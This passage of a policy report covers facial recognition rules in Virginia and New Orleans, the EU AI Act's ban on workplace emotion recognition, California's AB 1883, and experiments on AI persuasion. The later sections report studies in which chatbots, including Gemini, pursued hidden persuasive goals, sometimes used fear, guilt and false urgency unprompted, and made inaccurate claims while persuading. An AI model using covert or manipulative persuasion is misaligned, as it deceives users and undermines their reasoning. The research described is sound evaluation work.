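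Better accuracy is a weak explanation for the New Orleans police's push for broader facial recognition powers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained that neither the police nor Project NOLA had published credible evidence that the system was accurate. He added, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*, that no public logs showed how often it made wrong matches or led to mistaken arrests.

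### Did accuracy change lawmakers' minds?

Dave thinks it helped, and writes that recent studies had "eased lawmakers' reservations". But legislators could find conflicting evidence in federal tests. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security published tests that found little difference in accuracy by skin tone or sex. The same month, the General Services Administration reported that in its own tests, major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

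Every legislature could read the same NIST results, yet they made different choices. Vermont had banned almost all police use, and in 2021 it added an exception only for investigating child sex crimes. Officials in West Lafayette, Indiana, twice rejected a ban, citing the technology's value in investigations. California's 2019 ban on facial recognition in police body cameras lapsed in January 2023, after reports of smash-and-grab robberies made police more willing to oppose an extension. These differences follow local politics and fear of crime more closely than they follow error rates.

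The timing also suggests that better accuracy was not the main reason for Virginia's reversal. The state reversed itself about a year after passing its ban, and accuracy did not leap in that year. Accuracy probably mattered more to the terms of the new law. Legislators who wanted to help the police could answer the complaint about racial bias by requiring a minimum NIST score, which would have been much harder if no product could achieve one.

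### The arrest of Robert Williams

Opponents of the Virginia bill cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for shoplifting. After a theft from a watch shop in 2018, investigators took a grainy image from the shop's camera and searched for a match in a state collection that included driving licence photographs. The software wrongly flagged Williams's photograph as a likely match. Delegate Marcia Price told the legislature that when Williams denied the theft, an officer replied, "Well, the computer said you did."

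A high NIST score would not necessarily have protected him. The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022) objected that NIST's methods do not reflect how police use the software in the field. Police often search without a threshold, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates. If it returns 50 different people, at least 49 are innocent, and all 50 are if the thief is not in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list, and they cite evidence that people are often bad at comparing unfamiliar faces.

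Better software still helps, because it is more likely to rank the thief first when his photograph is in the database. But it cannot find him if his photograph isn't there, and a larger database is more likely to contain an innocent person who closely resembles him. An officer who has learned that the software is usually right may also check its suggestions less carefully.

Virginia's law protects people more directly by forbidding police to use a face match in applying for a warrant, so they must find other evidence first. That rule would be useful whatever the software's quality. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared checking the algorithm for bias to tackling police brutality by checking that "the gun isn't racist". The comparison understates the value of testing, since a biased algorithm can lead even a careful officer to the wrong person, but Keyes is right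 that testing the algorithm does not address how officers behave.

### When recognition works

Live facial recognition draws objections both to its errors and to the surveillance it allows. At NEC's setting, cameras that scanned 100,000 people who were not on a watchlist would produce about 100 false alerts, even with photographs as clear as NIST's. Greater accuracy would reduce that number, but it would also make the system better at following everyone else.

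A facial recognition network that identified nearly everybody could show who visited a clinic, a mosque or a protest, and who went with them, while one that identified one passer-by in ten would leave large gaps in its record of anyone's movements. Project NOLA told Michigan Public that it gives police details such as how often someone sells drugs and who is armed, which already involves watching people over time. Action Network's campaign letter *Stop Ordinance 35,137* objects that live recognition identifies anyone in a public place, whatever their criminal record, and that police could share the data with federal immigration officers.

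Supporters can answer that a watchlist limits the search to wanted people, and that accurate software spares innocent people from being stopped. Both points have some force, but the cameras have to scan every face to find the few on the list, and an official can lengthen the list without installing new cameras. The proposed ban on immigration uses was meant to address this, and its value would have depended on whether the city could enforce it.

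### Choosing the reason at the start

The argument from error won allies quickly, but it also set a standard for sellers to meet. Once sellers could cite a NIST score, legislators could permit the technology without dismissing the original complaint. Campaigners who would have opposed even perfectly accurate software then had to make a second argument, during a crime wave and against better-prepared lobbyists.

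Virginia's 2022 law dealt separately with three objections to police facial recognition. It addressed errors by requiring products to pass an accuracy test, and surveillance by banning real-time monitoring, even with accurate software. It addressed secrecy, the complaint that had started the process, by creating a duty to publish how police used the technology. Legislators set that duty to expire in July 2026, although better software does not make police more open about using it.

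However, stating the right reason for a limit is not enough without enforcement. When New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, it formally kept its limit on surveillance by not authorising live recognition by outsiders, but officers received Project NOLA's live alerts for about three years.

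## Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

Virginia's legislators wrote a minimum accuracy score into their law on facial recognition. The EU's legislators also considered accuracy when they banned emotion recognition at work and in education, but they mentioned it only in a recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Judges use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article or add an exception to it. The ban therefore applies regardless of how accurate a system is.

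### What the Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is intended "for medical or safety reasons". The ban applies to employers and schools as well as software companies.

Definitions elsewhere in the Act narrow the ban. It covers only software that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as an image of the face. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. Software may also detect an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses the expression to infer an emotion.

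In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. They are not binding, though regulators will probably follow them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission treats recruitment as part of the workplace and admissions as part of education. It also counts an attitude as an emotion, so a seller cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. But it does not apply the ban to software that detects emotions from written text alone.

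Small differences in what the software does can change its legal status:

| What the software does | How the Act treats it |
|---|---|
| Judges a call centre worker's mood from her voice | Banned |
| Judges the customer's mood on the same call | High-risk |
| Judges the worker's mood from the text of her emails | Outside the ban |
| Detects that a shop assistant is smiling | Outside the ban |
| Judges whether the smile is sincere | Probably banned |
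| Monitors office workers' stress to improve their wellbeing | Banned |
| Monitors a crane operator's stress to prevent accidents | May fall under the safety exception |
| Detects that a pilot is tired | Outside the ban |
| Tells border guards whether a traveller is lying | High-risk |

The Act permits some uses, which it calls "high-risk", only under conditions. Annex III lists these uses, including emotion recognition in general and, separately, polygraphs and similar tools for police, migration and border authorities. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, let people oversee it, make it suitably accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions. These duties come close to testing the provider's claims, but the provider of a lie detector listed under policing or borders checks its own compliance, without an outside examiner.

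The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, which may include some medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

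### The reasons for the ban

The European Commission's *Recital 44* gives the legislators' reasons. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, because emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. They feared that the systems would discriminate and intrude on people's rights and freedoms. They also pointed to the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a system's reading of someone's emotions could lead to unfavourable treatment.

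Prégent thinks that the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools rests primarily on the technology's unreliability, while the Future of Privacy Forum thinks that the main reason is unequal power. The ban's scope partly supports the second view. Doubts about the science apply to every use of the technology, so they cannot explain why legislators singled out workplaces and schools. Unequal power helps explain that choice, but power is at least as unequal in police stations and at borders, where legislators did not ban the technology.

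### If emotion recognition became reliable

Even if a company built a system that read emotions correctly in every group of people, and independent scientists confirmed it, the Act would still prohibit employers from using it to judge their staff. The concern about weak science would disappear, along with much of the concern about discrimination. But employers would still have more power than their staff, and the system would intrude further on people's inner lives because its readings would be accurate.

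If fined, the company could argue in a national court that the ban had become disproportionate. EU legislation must suit its purpose and must not burden people more than that purpose requires. The company might propose a milder rule, such as independent certification combined with each worker's consent. If the judges had serious doubts about the ban, they would have to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice, since only the EU's own courts can declare an EU law invalid.

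The challenge would probably fail. The Court of Justice normally judges a law by what legislators could know when they adopted it, and it rarely overturns a complex policy choice unless the choice is manifestly inappropriate. The law's defenders could also concede that the system works, because certified accuracy would not make its readings less intrusive, and a worker who needs her wages may still not feel free to refuse consent. If the recital had given weak science as the only reason for the ban, the ban would be much harder to defend.

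Prégent nevertheless calls the ban's justification "normatively fragile", because the protection may weaken as the technology improves. Her criticism understates the recital's point about power, and the ban as written would apply just as strongly to accurate systems. Her argument is more convincing as a political prediction, because companies with an accurate product could tell legislators that the first concern stated in the recital no longer applied.

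Article 112 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change, and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission can then propose an amendment that takes account of technical progress and effects on fundamental rights, but only the Parliament and the Council can adopt it.

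The Commission has more freedom over the high-risk list than over the prohibitions. It may act alone to remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if overall protection does not fall and neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. The high-risk duties on a reliable emotion detector for shops could therefore be lifted more easily than the ban on one for offices. But the prohibitions can change quickly too. The amending law of July 2026 added a ban on AI "nudification" apps two years after the Act came into force.

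### Smiles, moods and intentions

A company might not need an amendment if it describes its product carefully. An employer may use software that identifies an expression, provided that the software does not infer the feeling behind it. Prégent (2025) criticised this gap in *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban*, and her later thesis explains it. She quotes Andrew McStay, a researcher on emotional AI, who suggests that a call centre manager could arguably discipline an employee for sounding grumpy, as long as nobody inferred that the employee really was grumpy.

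The Commission's guidelines make this defence harder to sustain than McStay suggests. Under them, software identifies an emotion when it matches someone's voice to an emotion already programmed into it, and Recital 44 covers identifying emotions as well as inferring them. "Grumpy" describes an emotion, or at least an attitude, so the manager would be taking a considerable risk.

An employer who checked only for smiles would be at less legal risk. Prégent describes Mr. Smile, which the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon uses to monitor the "length and sincerity" of its employees' smiles. In the EU, Aeon could probably measure the length legally, but not the sincerity. Canon's smile-detecting office cameras might also be legal.

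This gap makes sense if the objection to emotion recognition is that it doesn't work, since software can detect a smile correctly. It makes much less sense if the objection is to the employer's power over a cashier who has to smile all day.

The Act's ban may also fail to cover predictions of what people intend to do. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban applies to, for example, software that predicts from an employee's face that she plans to resign. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* supports this reading because it fits the purpose of protecting workers.

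Prégent also objects that a provider can avoid high-risk status by documenting that its system poses no significant risk. However, this exemption, in Article 6(3), is not available to systems on the high-risk list that profile people. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* quote the EU's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. Most software that labels an individual's emotions seems to do that.

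### Why allow the other uses?

If the science is unsound, it seems odd to allow the same software in clinics, on building sites and at borders. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls the Act "a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle". That principle allows regulators to restrict something that could do serious harm before scientists are certain that it does. Caso objects that legislators recorded serious doubts about emotion recognition and then prohibited it "only in very delimited cases".

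The best defence of the safety exception is that the cost of a mistake depends on what people do with the result. Suppose a sensor warns that a crane operator is too distressed to concentrate, and only one warning in 50 is right. Giving the operator a break is worthwhile if

*q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

Here *q* is the probability that the warning is right, *A* is the harm that a justified break prevents, and *B* is the loss from an unnecessary one. With *q* at 1/50, *A* has to be more than 49 times *B*, which is easily true if the break prevents a fatal accident. An employer who used the same warnings to choose whom to dismiss would unfairly dismiss 49 people for each one judged correctly.

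A legislature can therefore accept an error rate for one purpose and reject it for another. The defence works for weak evidence, but the sensor must still do better than chance, since otherwise the employer could prevent as many accidents by giving breaks at random.

The Commission's guidelines also limit both exceptions. Therapeutic uses should involve medical devices with a CE mark, which a device may carry only if it meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so employers cannot invoke it to prevent theft or fraud. They must show an explicit need for the system and may not reuse the data for another purpose. Wolters Kluwer adds that they must consider whether a less invasive method would work. Under these conditions, the exceptions combine testing of claims with limits on use.

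Police and border uses are harder to defend. A false reading there may lead to questioning or refusal of entry rather than a short break, and a traveller can hardly leave. Bouchagiar notes that the Parliament's proposed ban on police use was unconditional and rested partly on doubts about the science. The Act's duty to tell people about an emotion recognition system also has an exception for detecting, preventing and investigating crimes, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*.

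One such system was iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded lie detection project that Marda and Jakubowska criticised. Researchers tested it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, using a virtual border guard that asked travellers about their background and reasons for entering the EU. In September 2023 the Court of Justice denied access to documents about the project to protect commercial interests. The Act would classify a similar system as high-risk but would not prohibit it.

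Supporters of automated lie detection can again compare it with human judgment. In an EU experiment that Prégent describes, an American system called AVATAR questioned people and caught 85% of impostors, while human officers caught 67%. AVATAR wrongly flagged 15% of innocent people, while the officers wrongly flagged up to 80%.

Those results would still be poor at a real border. If one traveller in 1,000 were an impostor, AVATAR would flag about 1,500 honest people among every 10,000 travellers to catch eight or nine impostors. The comparison with the officers is also doubtful, since no working border could stop close to 80% of honest travellers.

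A more modest defence is that classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful. Other EU and national laws still apply, so a court could forbid a border lie detector on privacy grounds. But this defence relies on those laws to protect travellers, and the Act's own safeguards for such systems will not apply until December 2027. Caso's criticism is therefore much stronger for borders and policing than for medicine or safety.

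### Enforcement

The Future of Privacy Forum cites no fine under Article 5(1)(f) in its account of the ban. Its example of enforcement is a 2022 decision under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Budapest Bank had used AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings of customers and employees. Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority said the bank should have weighed its employees' interests separately because their subordinate position made them vulnerable, a reason that would apply equally if the software were accurate.

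The Hungarian case suggests that regulators could act against some uses outside the ban, including emotion recognition used on customers. But they may not act consistently, because each country chooses its own authorities to enforce the AI Act.

### California's ban

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law against reading workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also bars using these tools to collect data from employees' brains and nerves.

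California's legislators included no finding that emotion recognition fails and no exemption for systems that work. They treated it as surveillance and grouped it with the collection of neural data, which is worrying mainly because the data may reveal something real. An earlier version of the bill also covered recognising people by their walk, a technology the bill's author called "extremely powerful", according to a California Legislature committee analysis. The law therefore relies on the danger and efficacy-independent rationales, and a more accurate product would give employers no obvious argument for repeal.

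It is broader than the EU's ban in some ways and narrower in others. It does not require biometric data, so it could cover software that looks for anger in employees' emails. But it defines an employee as someone whom an employer employs, which seems to leave out job applicants. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. Like the American polygraph law of 1988, it exempts some defence work.

The law also allows tools that "ensure safety", but the wording is unclear. It may permit an employer to read emotions for safety reasons, or only confirm that other safety tools remain legal.

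Other American proposals concern chatbots. Lance Eliot, a Forbes columnist, criticised them in a column that also appeared as MEXC's *Lawmakers Aiming To Prohibit AI From Detecting Human Emotions Or Mental States* (2026). He thinks current AI detects emotions relatively well, and that a ban on detection would be unworkable. If a user writes that she feels frustrated after a terrible day, a chatbot cannot understand the sentence without registering the emotion. Eliot would instead regulate what companies do with the emotions they detect, for example by requiring the user's consent or forbidding their use for advertising or political persuasion.

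A US federal bill introduced in July 2026 takes a similar approach. It would prevent chatbot companies from using personal data to profile a user's "emotional vulnerabilities", according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*. Such a profile is most dangerous when it is accurate, because the company then knows which weaknesses to exploit.

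## How far AI models can manipulate people: the experiments

The chatbot bill in the US Congress is based on the assumption that a company can use a person's weaknesses to change their behavior. Researchers have tested AI's influence in well over 100,000 conversations, and people's opinions often change substantially right after a chat. But most of these experiments measured persuasion in general, which includes honest argument as well as manipulation.

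A chatbot can get a saver to switch funds by explaining the fees, which is persuasion with evidence, or by exaggerating a danger until she panics, which is manipulation. Her money ends up in the same fund either way, so an experiment that records only her choice does not show which method the chatbot used. Changing her beliefs also does not guarantee that she will act on them, since she may agree that the new fund is better and still leave her money where it is.

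### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they call its *propensity*, separately from the resulting change in people's beliefs or behaviour, which they call its *efficacy* (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

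The nine studies covered public policy, investment and health in each country. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these chats, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

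Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices that they believed were real. One was free, such as whether to sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. In the other, they could donate their bonus for taking part to a campaign group, invest it, or spend it on a trial of the supplement.

The percentages below come from the study's counts, and the figures in brackets are its odds ratios. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

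| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, given only a goal | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83)* | 49% (2.10)* |
| Policy: hardened their view | 47% | 55% (1.39)* | 56% (1.46)* |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)* | 40% (1.34)* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05)* | 65% (3.44)* |
| Finance: hardened their view | 17% | 42% (3.53)* | 49% (4.76)* |
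| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38)* | 62% (1.52)* |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)* |
| Health: hardened their view | 58% | 50% (0.73)* | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the row with an odds ratio of 3.44, the share of people who changed sides rose from 35% to 65%, so it nearly doubled rather than growing 3.44 times. "Hardened" means that people who were neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

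Gemini clearly beat the cards on policy and finance, and it moved beliefs more than behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that it was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The health cards included what looked like reviews by other users, and 58% of views hardened after people read them, compared with 17% for the finance cards. When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate people, views hardened more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Every group in the study received some information, so the study cannot show how many people would have changed their minds without any.

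Akbulut and colleagues compared how often people in each country changed their opinions or acted, but did not give odds ratios for each country. India differed from the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act and to pay on health and policy, though they hardened their views less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to harden their views on policy and to donate. These comparisons pool the conditions, apparently including the people who only read cards, so they show that people in India responded differently to the studies, but not that AI influences them more.

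### Did more manipulation have more effect?

Another AI model checked Gemini's responses in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. Although tactics appeared more than three times as often with the instructions, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

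The tactics may still work despite this result. The share of people who changed sides was about 3 percentage points higher with the manipulative instructions, but given the sample size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points lower to 10 points higher. The experiment also compared more manipulation with less, rather than with none. And the AI judge was unreliable on difficult cases. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be hard.

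Telling Gemini to manipulate people made a significant difference in three of the eight finance and health comparisons. In both subjects, more people's existing views grew stronger, and in health, more people also changed their minds. The researchers did not count manipulative tactics in those conversations, so the difference may have come from manipulation or from the other version being told not to make things up.

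People's views changed less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources. These correlations do not show which tactics work, because a model may turn to guilt only when someone is already resisting. The study shows that Gemini sometimes uses manipulative tactics without being instructed to, and that talking to it can change people's minds, but it does not show that the tactics cause the change.

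### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger experiments on political opinions suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses. These came from 42,357 people, according to a summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

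The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted average agreement by almost 12 points out of 100. This could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
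| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, with open models | 2.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, with commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained a second model to pick replies by predicting which of at least 12 possible answers would persuade the listener most. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A developer's choices in the later stages of training can therefore affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does.

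The small effect of personal information casts further doubt on the power that Cambridge Analytica claimed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that tailoring does help, but it relied partly on people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which may differ from how much it changed their views. None of these experiments settles whether the fear behind the chatbot bill is justified. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's opinions and facts such as age and party, which are much less intimate than what someone might confess to a chatbot over months.

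Factual claims made the models more persuasive, but only 81% of the models' claims overall were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information to persuade, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. They do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive.

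Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections. They asked 2,306 Americans how they intended to vote in the 2024 presidential election, then had each chat with a model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that a chat raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that specific evidence and examples helped. Models supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. News reports differ on how far models supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51 points and Polskie Radio gives 2.3.

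The team tested 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections and found shifts of up to 10 points. About one in ten participants switched their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), but the researchers did not observe how anyone voted. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

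### More claims than anyone can check

By 2026, AI could persuade people in text conversations better than experts could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared several groups of people with AI models, from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One group consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they did well. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

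Speed seems to explain the gap. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and length, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's suspicions that a partner was making things up had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

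This makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. A listener may have learned something from the 37 claims and changed her mind for good reasons. Or she may have checked none of them and assumed that anyone with so much to say must be right, in which case the claims bypassed her reasoning even if they were all true. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. A regulator who looks only for threats, guilt or flattery would miss the second.

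### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions and getting them to act may require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

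Arguing with facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of strategies, including appeals to emotion and identity, raised it by 23.7. Across the versions tested, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. The researchers could compare only 15 versions in the first experiment and 8 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate connection. Still, the result suggests that opinion surveys alone may be a poor guide to a model's influence on behaviour.

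One reason for the difference is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while most of the additional signatures came from people who did. Helping people act on a view they already hold is hardly manipulation in itself. But the researchers had told the models to hide their persuasive purpose, and Akbulut and colleagues count openness about one's goals as part of rational persuasion. By that standard, the conversations were not fully honest, even when every fact in them was true.

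AI can also persuade people to give away money, at least in small amounts. In the study of expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Nobody knows whether a model would have the same advantage when asking for £1,000.

### How long the effects last

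Most of the change in opinion fades within months. In the 2025 experiments on British opinions, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third remained. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the original chat.

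A shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation is small but hard to dismiss, because participants had little reason to keep trying to please the researchers for so long. Even an effect that fades can influence a decision made soon after the chat. A voter may cast her ballot before the effect fades, and a donor who later loses enthusiasm cannot easily get her money back.

### Would it work outside a paid study?

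The conditions of these experiments distort the results in different directions.

| Condition | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Researchers pay people to take part | Overstates influence, because few people would debate policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes unpaid |
| Nobody argues the other side | Overstates it, because rival messages would partly cancel out |
| Most measurements come straight after the chat | Overstates lasting influence |
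| Some studies use invented funds and supplements | Overstates it, because people have no experience of them to rely on |
| DeepMind's control group reads one-sided cards | Understates AI's total influence, because the cards persuade people too |
| People have one or a few short chats | Probably understates what a trusted companion could do over months |
| Ethics rules forbid serious harm | Understates what a malicious operator could do |
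| Participants know that they are in a study | Unclear, because they may be on their guard or may try to please the researchers |

Comparisons with political advertising need similar care, because conversations usually take much longer than advertisements. Polskie Radio reports that the American effects were about four times as large as those of video advertisements in earlier elections, but part of that advantage may come from the extra time. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, participants could chat with a model for up to 500 seconds, while the human advocate's video lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

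A field experiment published in November 2026 avoided several of these problems. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third also used an ordinary chatbot but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion had little effect on people's political views.

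This experiment is the best evidence so far about everyday use, and it suggests that results from paid surveys greatly exaggerate how much a political chatbot could covertly persuade people. A likely reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it has few chances to persuade them. The experiment did not test conversations about health, money or relationships, which people may ask about much more often, or a chatbot that raised economic policy unprompted.

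An earlier field experiment is much less useful. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics in those comments. The Zurich researchers stopped the experiment, and their results circulated only as an anonymous summary. Even a sound result would probably overstate AI's influence on people who had not asked to have their views challenged.

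The number of people a chatbot reaches may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose that a campaign got 2% of voters to have a conversation as effective as those in the study of expert persuaders. Average opinion across the whole electorate would shift by

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points

and by only about 0.04 points several months later. That could decide an extremely close vote on the day, but it is far from control over public opinion. A company whose chatbot already talks to a large share of voters would not face the same limit, although the field experiment suggests that each voter would be harder to move.

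### What is still unproven

The experiments support the claim that current models can shift opinions substantially for a short time, outperform skilled people at this in text, and prompt people to take small actions. They do not support the claim that a chatbot can control what people think, that it gains much from basic personal information, or that it has decided an election. It is still unclear whether manipulative tactics add anything to ordinary argument, and the DeepMind study does not prove that these tactics are harmless or that they work.

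An experiment could settle this by having one model argue for the same conclusion in two ways. With one group of people, it would state its aim openly and use only accurate, relevant evidence. With a second group, it could also use manipulative tactics, while making the same number of claims at the same speed. A third group would not discuss the subject. The conversations should take place over several weeks in a chatbot that people already use, on subjects they already ask about, and with rival arguments available elsewhere. The researchers would record what people did as well as what they said they believed.

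Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

people in each group, where *p* is the share who take the action. If about 40% sign a petition and the tactics add 2 percentage points, that comes to 9,600 people per group. DeepMind had about 1,200.

The researchers should also tell participants afterwards how the model tried to influence them, and let them reconsider. If people who used the manipulative version reversed their decisions much more often than those who used the honest one, that would be good evidence that the tactics had bypassed their reasoning. The test would be imperfect, because some people defend a choice simply because they have made it. It would also have to involve decisions that people can safely reverse, so it could not show directly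 what happens when a model persuades someone to hand over their savings or stop taking their medicine.

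## Rules for AI models that can manipulate people

A chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking their medicine may already be illegal in the EU, depending on how it does so. Neither EU law nor the published policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI set a numerical limit on how persuasive a model may be, so how these rules apply depends largely on their definitions of manipulation and harm.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

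Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using manipulative AI systems, but only when several conditions hold together. The Future of Privacy Forum takes them from the European Commission's guidelines:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, which means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
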